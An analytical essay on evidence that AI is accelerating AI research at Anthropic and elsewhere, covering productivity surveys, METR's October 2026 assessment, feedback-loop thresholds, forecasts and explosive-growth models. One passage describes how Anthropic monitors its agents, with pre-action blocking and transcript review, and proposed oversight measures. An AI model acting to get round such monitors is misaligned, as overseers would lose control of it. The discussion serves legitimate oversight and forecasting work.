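Better tools probably explain part of the change. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but also that the trial missed many of the largest gains. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves no time on eight of them and cuts the other two to 12 minutes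 each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 16.4, a saving of 18%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, and is redesigning the study.

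### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal 4x increase in productivity would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if each of its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour without burning out.

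People may give such high answers partly because they are thinking of speed when the question is about value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR put the question. The two can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have been done, so its value is that of the fixes themselves, which may be much less than that of four years of an engineer's time.

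Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

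The trend may be more reliable than the level, if people exaggerate by about the same factor each year. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. But respondents gave all three answers in 2026, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a guess.

METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company used in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small (fewer than 20 people), the answer options were too coarse, and the framing needed changing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, but pointed out that AI could speed up research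 substantially well before it automated all of it. The later poll of 130 people has a better sample, but respondents still had to imagine how they would have worked without AI.

In another experiment, METR (2026) used a language model instead of people to make the estimates. From 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff in January 2026, the model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Like the answers about speed, these figures cover only tasks people chose to use AI for, and some of those tasks might never have been worth doing by hand.

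### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa instead calculates the uplift implied by Anthropic's code figure. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the formula from the opening example gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

That formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, to 1. Surprisingly, the result hardly changes for other values:

| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
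|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If σ is 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers move most of their time to other work. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding 23 times as fast, which frees up a lot of time. If σ is 2, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. A lower σ therefore makes extra code less useful but implies a larger speed-up, and these two effects almost cancel out when the increase in code is close to e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure is 8.

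The share of researchers' time that coding took before AI matters much more. Kwa assumes half, which is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Uplift is 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. For an uplift of at least 2, the share must have been at least a third.

The calculation also treats every line as equally useful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, the middle of that range, reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than critical code, uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code because it has become fun. But AI presumably helps with more than coding, which the calculation ignores. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, which others at METR dispute.

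With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 would double its speed. The 1.7 figure fits Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), describes the company's AI research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The employees' estimate of a fourfold uplift fits less well, because with the same weights it would make progress 2.1 times as fast. Either the employees overestimated their uplift, or people's work contributes less to progress than Greenblatt's weights imply.

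### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. By their rule of multiplying elasticities along a loop, the answer depends on three numbers:

1. The returns to research, r, which they put at 1.
2. How much research effort rises when a model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They leave this open.
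3. How many ECI points better algorithms bring. Across many models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency does the same.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1, so the second number has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

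They derive 9% per point from the employees' fourfold estimate by assuming that AI gave no uplift when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. That model is 16 points below Opus 4.8, and the 16th root of 4 is 1.09, so a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. With that figure, the whole product is about 0.56.

The 9% is the weakest part of the calculation, and most of the obvious corrections lower it. The employees estimated their own output, while research effort also includes compute for experiments, which AI does not multiply. Greenblatt's weights allow for this:

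| Uplift over the 16 points | Research effort gained per point | Product (above 1 is self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, with no allowance for compute | 9% | 0.56 |
| 4, with a weight of 0.55 | 5% | 0.31 |
| 2.5, with a weight of 0.55 | 3% | 0.20 |

The starting point is also doubtful. If uplift was already 1.3 in early 2025, as METR's respondents remembered, the 9% in the first row becomes 7%. The employees were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

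The most important correction goes the other way, because the 9% is an average and acceleration depends on the effect of the next point. Suppose the first eight points raised uplift only to 1.3 and the next eight raised it to 4. Each of the later points would then have raised uplift by 15%, right at the threshold, although the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that the loop was too weak on average over the whole period, but much poorer evidence about its strength at the end.

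The other two numbers are also uncertain. The threshold depends heavily on r, and the 6.5 points rest on the assumption that better algorithms improve a model as much as extra compute does, at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which makes this assumption doubtful.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the effect of an extra ECI point without a survey. Data on the trade-off between better models and more computation imply that one more point is worth roughly as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much this adds to research depends on how important AI labour is. If a company spends its money well, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI should reflect that importance. If the share is 10%, one more point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. To reach the threshold, running AI would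 have to take about half of the budget if a point is worth 30% more AI researchers, and all of it if a point is worth 15% more. This suggests a weaker loop than the survey does, but the trade-off data are from 2023, and no company has published the share.

### What companies could measure and publish

Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to release that share. They also ask for the share of technical advances that come from AI, and for the training compute of models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. Experiments with randomly chosen budgets, which Ho and Whitfill also want, would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. METR likewise advises companies to survey managers or productivity researchers, and to ask about value instead of speed.

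Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. Some are fairly easy to compile, such as the number of researchers, how a company divides its compute between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on compute, which should rise if AI is replacing people. Others take more work, such as tracking how researchers spend their time with software, or running trials that compare AI alone, people alone and mixed teams. They recommend comparing safety research with capabilities research throughout, because progress in safety is harder to measure and AI may therefore speed it up less.

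Several of the measures concern oversight, such as the proportion of AI-written code and analyses that turn out to have defects, broken down by how closely people had checked them. Chan and colleagues think the measures work best in combination. For example, a rise in defects and a larger role for AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying together than either would be alone. Companies could report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Outside groups could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources.

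Anthropic has started to publish some figures of this kind. According to IT之家, its September 2026 release covers how it divides compute between AI R&D and safety research, and how it monitors its agents. In August, a system that checks agents' actions before they are carried out blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer.

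According to *Comprehension Audits*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of any measure would lead it to limit the use of AI in research. Chan and colleagues do not propose a clear cut-off either, and some of their measures, such as defect rates, would show a problem only after it had happened.

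## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic's models probably improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and by the end of that year AI was probably the main reason for the speedup. These are the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal data that AI companies normally keep secret.

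### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but it gave METR free use of its models.

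The team did not try out unreleased models, but they saw the models' scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that they also knew when each model had become available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can start helping with research before the public hears of it, and Anthropic never releases some of its models.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the recent trend on METR's graph is 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

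The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the real speed-up was smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

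Most of the team thought a doubled pace was likely, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This judgement applies only to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of the company's benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic kept adding compute, but a steady increase would only have kept scores rising at the old pace.

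That leaves AI assistance, hiring and new research ideas. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff sometimes didn't test ideas that needed a day or two of coding, but now try far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR concluded that other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

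If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI causes 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same figure implied by Kwa's estimate of individual uplift. With the same 80% share, AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast if the current pace is 1.3, and about 2.1 times as fast if it is 3.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said many of its conclusions matched his own. Even METR, which had the full data, found that much of the redacted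 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR also reported some problems with the process. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team discussed a role with Anthropic and declined its job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

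*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis of bottlenecks is not public, so readers cannot check this finding, which would otherwise be important. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life".

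### Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It has two conditions, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Overall progress in capabilities is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
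2. The automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97.

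METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

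Cotra may be right, but METR's figure does not settle the matter. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, whereas METR's is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR itself warns that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the earlier pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. The estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so it can't show whether a company is above or below 2.

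### Time horizons and other trends

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

METR earlier estimated a doubling every 7 months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the same rate as in *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's previous update. The trend therefore seems to have sped up once and then held steady. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. If a company raises that share from 1% to 50%, its compute for reinforcement learning grows fiftyfold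 relative to the total, but it can do this only once. The slowdown had not happened by November.

The time horizon benchmark consists mostly of software tasks with checkable answers, and work that passes a test isn't always useful. METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller studies, reports that project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in one popular benchmark. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the time horizon benchmark is too poorly designed to deserve the importance people attach to it. A tenfold longer horizon also doesn't mean tenfold faster research, since most of the research could still be work that the benchmark leaves out.

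Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. It fitted several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to past data and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

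A total can also grow at an increasing rate when none of its parts does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of it, as the new sector did in the earlier example of a two-part economy.

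### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

If AI is speeding up research, the rate of discovery should rise. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered public records of discoveries and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, so some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change is in computer security. The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) rose sharply in several widely used products:

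| Software | Vulnerabilities in all of 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

For cURL and OpenSSL, most of the extra reports mention AI. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's do, but Microsoft has said that AI helps defenders find more flaws. These counts don't measure how much each flaw matters. Most of cURL's new flaws are of low severity. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10%, while the total grew by 45%, though attacks can come months or years after a flaw is disclosed. Spending may also explain some of the rise. Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws.

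In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint archive rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But more papers need not mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), Brand found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper, and no fall in errors in theorems since 2022. Lists of open problems are a better guide to discoveries. Mathematicians solved 13 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In 2026, AI helped to solve one problem and half of another, and three mathematicians solved a third problem.

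Cunningham and Rush concluded in August that mathematics had accelerated somewhat. They noted that many discoveries reportedly needed no expert prompting. For example, Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis came after Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and let the model make the mathematical choices. But experts may still have helped choose problems, train the models or check the solutions.

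Algorithms are more relevant to the feedback loop, and public data on them show no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent change. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, got between 8% and 13% faster in each of three annual releases but less than 1% faster in 2025. People proved every record bound on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with matrix size, and the six improvements since 2010 were tiny. An AI system did cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but that was not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

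Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, because in January 2026 a simple AI system improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. They suggest that people may have spent less on searching for algorithms than for security flaws, or that algorithms may be harder for AI to improve. Companies may also be keeping their discoveries secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps with building leading AI models, so outside researchers have weaker tools for this work than its own staff do. Secrecy would explain why METR found an acceleration inside Anthropic that doesn't appear in the public record, but nobody outside can test that explanation.

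### Three explanations for one doubling

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's progress may have sped up later than OpenAI's simply because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new pace. Nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were not good enough then. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If new training methods had caused the first doubling and AI assistance a second, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

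This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. The two explanations differ on why the pace was still high a year later. New training methods could sustain a faster pace as long as a company can keep giving them a larger share of its compute. METR saw evidence, which the public has not seen, that AI had become the main cause.

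Anthropic's scores may also have improved more than its models did. According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most benchmarks are too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its place on the scale is less certain, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower its score. But tuning models to tests could produce an apparent acceleration only if the tuning increased after October 2025. If tuning had always inflated Anthropic's progress by 20%, the old and new paces would both be too high, but their ratio would still be right. The acceleration also appears in Epoch AI's public index, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation.

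The third possibility is that the loop has begun to compound, with each model speeding up work on the next by more than its predecessor did. AECI points measure something like the logarithm of capability, so a steady rise in points means capability is growing exponentially. If the loop were compounding, points would rise at an increasing rate.

One year of data cannot separate these explanations, as some simple examples show. Each begins with an old pace of 15 points a year:

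| What happened after October 2025 | Points gained in the first year | Points gained in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump of 14 points, then the old pace | 29 | 15 |
| A lasting change to a faster pace | 29 | 29 |
| A rise to 20 points a year, then a pace that doubles every year | 29 | 58 |

The timing of scores within the first year helps a little in telling a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace, but there are only a few models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, it was defensible to see a jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend but Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from a different family, only about 1 point above. The newer internal models make a jump alone less likely. When METR added them, the estimated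 acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

The second year will therefore be more informative than the first. If the pace falls back towards 15 points, that would suggest a one-off gain. If it rises to 60 without faster growth in staff or compute, that would suggest compounding, though it would not show that growth was heading for a singularity. If it stays at 29, the result would be harder to interpret, because AI could still be the cause if ideas were getting harder to find as quickly as AI was speeding up research.

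Progress at other companies offers a second way to identify the cause. If AI assistance causes the acceleration, OpenAI's pace should double again, since its researchers also rely heavily on coding agents. If new training methods are the cause, each company should speed up once, after adopting them. If models were tuned to the benchmarks, their gains should shrink on tasks the developers have never seen. A company could test the effect of AI assistance more directly by randomly varying how much AI its research teams can use, but none has reported doing so.

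### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important update on AI risk in the past couple of years, because doubling overall progress must require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. The argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

Suppose AI progress used to be one unit a year, half from more compute and half from better methods. If progress doubles to two units a year and compute still contributes half a unit, methods must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If methods had supplied two thirds of the original progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

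Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, as in the earlier formula with σ equal to 1, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore puts the current uplift at perhaps 10, with a lot of uncertainty, as if every Anthropic researcher had ten days to work for each day that passes.

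In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. This fits Cotra's figure but is weak evidence for it, because people overestimate such gains and tend to report speed instead of value. The effect on overall progress also depends on how people's work and compute are weighted. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of only 3.5 times would double overall progress.

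The extrapolation then assumes that the acceleration compounds. If researchers now do a year's work in about a month, better models should soon let them do it in less time. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A simplified calculation shows how the condition produces such a short timescale. Suppose the pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. Anthropic made the first two years' worth between October 2025 and October 2026, at double the old speed. The next two years' worth would take six months at four times the old speed, and the ones after that would take three months, then six weeks, and so on, so the pace would have doubled infinitely many times by October 2027.

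Now suppose that each doubling of the pace takes twice as much progress as the last. The next doubling would require as much progress as used to take four years. At four times the old speed, that would take one year, as would every later doubling. The pace would still grow quickly, reaching 16 times the old speed by October 2028, but without the sudden explosion. If further progress did not raise the pace at all, Anthropic would keep making as much progress each year as used to take two. METR's data are compatible with all three cases, so the one-year date comes mainly from the assumption about compounding.

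### How forecasters have responded

METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. He thinks AI might fully automate its own development within a year. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the index can jump when many tasks move from one category to the next, so dates extrapolated from it are unreliable.

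*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened the group's forecasts. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. A mistake about Anthropic could make both these forecasts and Cotra's too early, so they don't independently confirm Cotra's argument.

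A larger panel expects AI to take decades to surpass top professionals. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a poll from April and May. Respondents were asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

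The wording of the question explains part of the gap. Surpassing strong professionals in every such occupation requires much more than automating AI research, and a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay it. The panel also answered before METR's assessment and some of the year's most striking results, so its dates may already be too late. But the difference is too large for the wording alone to explain. The AI Futures forecasters think a similarly broad milestone could well arrive before 2028, because they expect automated researchers to remove the remaining obstacles quickly. Anyone who doubts that the loop will compound has much less reason to choose an earlier date.

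Forecasters could also predict the acceleration itself. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), defined a threefold speed-up as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows more than it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Doubling the earlier pace would not meet this definition, because it would produce only four years' worth of progress in two years.

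## Would faster AI research also speed up the economy, politics and culture?

METR's doubled pace describes models at one AI company. The rest of the world would speed up only if the gains spread beyond the laboratory. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes several ways this could happen.

AI could do research in other fields. The world has about 10 million scientists, so a few hundred million AI systems, each as productive as a scientist, would multiply the research workforce many times over. AI could also earn money, which its owners would spend on more chips to run more AI. Robots could replace workers in production, including in making more robots. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year. If their owners converted them to make robots, as American carmakers converted theirs to make military planes in the Second World War,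 they might be able to make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year.

### Several loops at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one economic model. The model has several research sectors, and progress in one can make research in the others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI software researchers, and better software lets the same chips run more AI chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth is hyper-exponential, which the paper calls "explosive", if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

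According to their summary in World Commerce Review, checking this condition requires knowing only labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each research sector, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI has taken over.

A simplified version shows how the loops add up. Suppose workers receive two thirds of output, AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and owners always spend the same share of output on compute. The returns to research, r, are 0.32 for technology in general and 1 for AI software, as in earlier estimates. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold (about four doublings) and the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold (about 20 doublings), so r for chips is about 5.

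Now let the AI workforce grow by 1%. In production, this raises output by 0.67f%. Part of the extra output goes into buildings and equipment, which raise output further, and the total eventually comes to f%. Spending on compute rises by the same percentage, and so does the AI workforce. The research sectors add to this:

| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Further growth of the AI workforce |
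|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | f% |
| General research, which raises output | 0.48f% |
| Chip research, which makes compute cheaper | 5f% |
| Software research, which lets each chip run more AI | f% |
| All four | about 7.5f% |

Growth is explosive if the total is above 1%, so f has to be above about 13%. The full model gives the same threshold, but in that model automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in production, compared with five times here.

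The effect of automation rises steeply near the threshold. If f is 8%, the first 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If f is 12%, the total is 10%. Above about 13%, the total grows without limit. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks would already double the economy's long-run growth rate.

### Where the six years come from

In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified calculation, software research contributes 1 to the total, which is exactly the threshold. Automating 5% of tasks in the other sectors adds another 0.32, mostly from chip research.

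The date is therefore very sensitive to r for software. If r is 0.7 instead of 1, the total is 1.02. Growth is still explosive, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues warn that a loop so close to the threshold may take many decades to reach infinity. If r is 0.5, the total is 0.82 and there is no explosion. Published estimates of r include both 0.5 and 0.7. The date also depends on the returns to chip research, which could fall as chips approach physical limits.

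The simulation also assumes that software research has been fully automated and does not predict when that will happen. The six-year path to infinity starts at that point, so it is not a forecast of infinity in 2032.

The most important assumption is that no task is a bottleneck. The model combines tasks the way the earlier formula combines compute and labour when σ is 1, so enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. This is hard to reconcile with history, because machines have taken over far more than 13% of the work people did in 1800, yet growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady since then.

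### Tasks that stay slow

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that essential tasks that are hard to improve can limit growth even when machines do nearly everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu recount this finding in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023).

Take a clinic where each treatment requires an hour of diagnosis and an hour of nursing. AI halves the staff time needed for diagnosis every year. Nurses, whom nobody can replace, get 2% more productive a year. Staff who no longer have to diagnose patients move to nursing:

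| Year | Minutes of diagnosis | Minutes of nursing | Treatments per 100 staff hours | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 50 | – |
| 1 | 30 | 58.8 | 68 | 35% |
| 2 | 15 | 57.7 | 83 | 22% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 56.5 | 94 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 54.3 | 107 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 49.2 | 122 | 2% |

Diagnosis keeps improving exponentially, but after ten years it takes almost no time, so further improvement adds almost nothing. The clinic then grows only as fast as nursing improves.

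A bottleneck can still allow enormous change. If nursing takes 6 of the original 120 minutes, the clinic treats 13 times as many patients per staff hour after five years and 24 times as many after ten. People living through those years would call them explosive, even though growth slows to about 4% by the tenth year.

AI could also take over nursing gradually. Suppose that automated tasks cost nothing and staff spend all their time on the remaining tasks. If AI automates 2% of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2% a year, even when machines already do 99% of the original work. This may be why growth has stayed steady through two centuries of automation. If AI automates half of the remaining tasks every year, output doubles every year. Growth is hyper-exponential only if AI automates a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

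Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter. They cite recent work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which a glut of AI workers makes each additional one less useful, so AI-driven growth trails off. They reply that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. The mathematics is correct, but the outcome then depends on how fast AI can learn the hardest remaining jobs, which nobody can yet estimate well.

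### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish automating research from automating production. They find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. The effect of automating research alone is less certain, because some limits on research might remain no matter how many machines worked on it.

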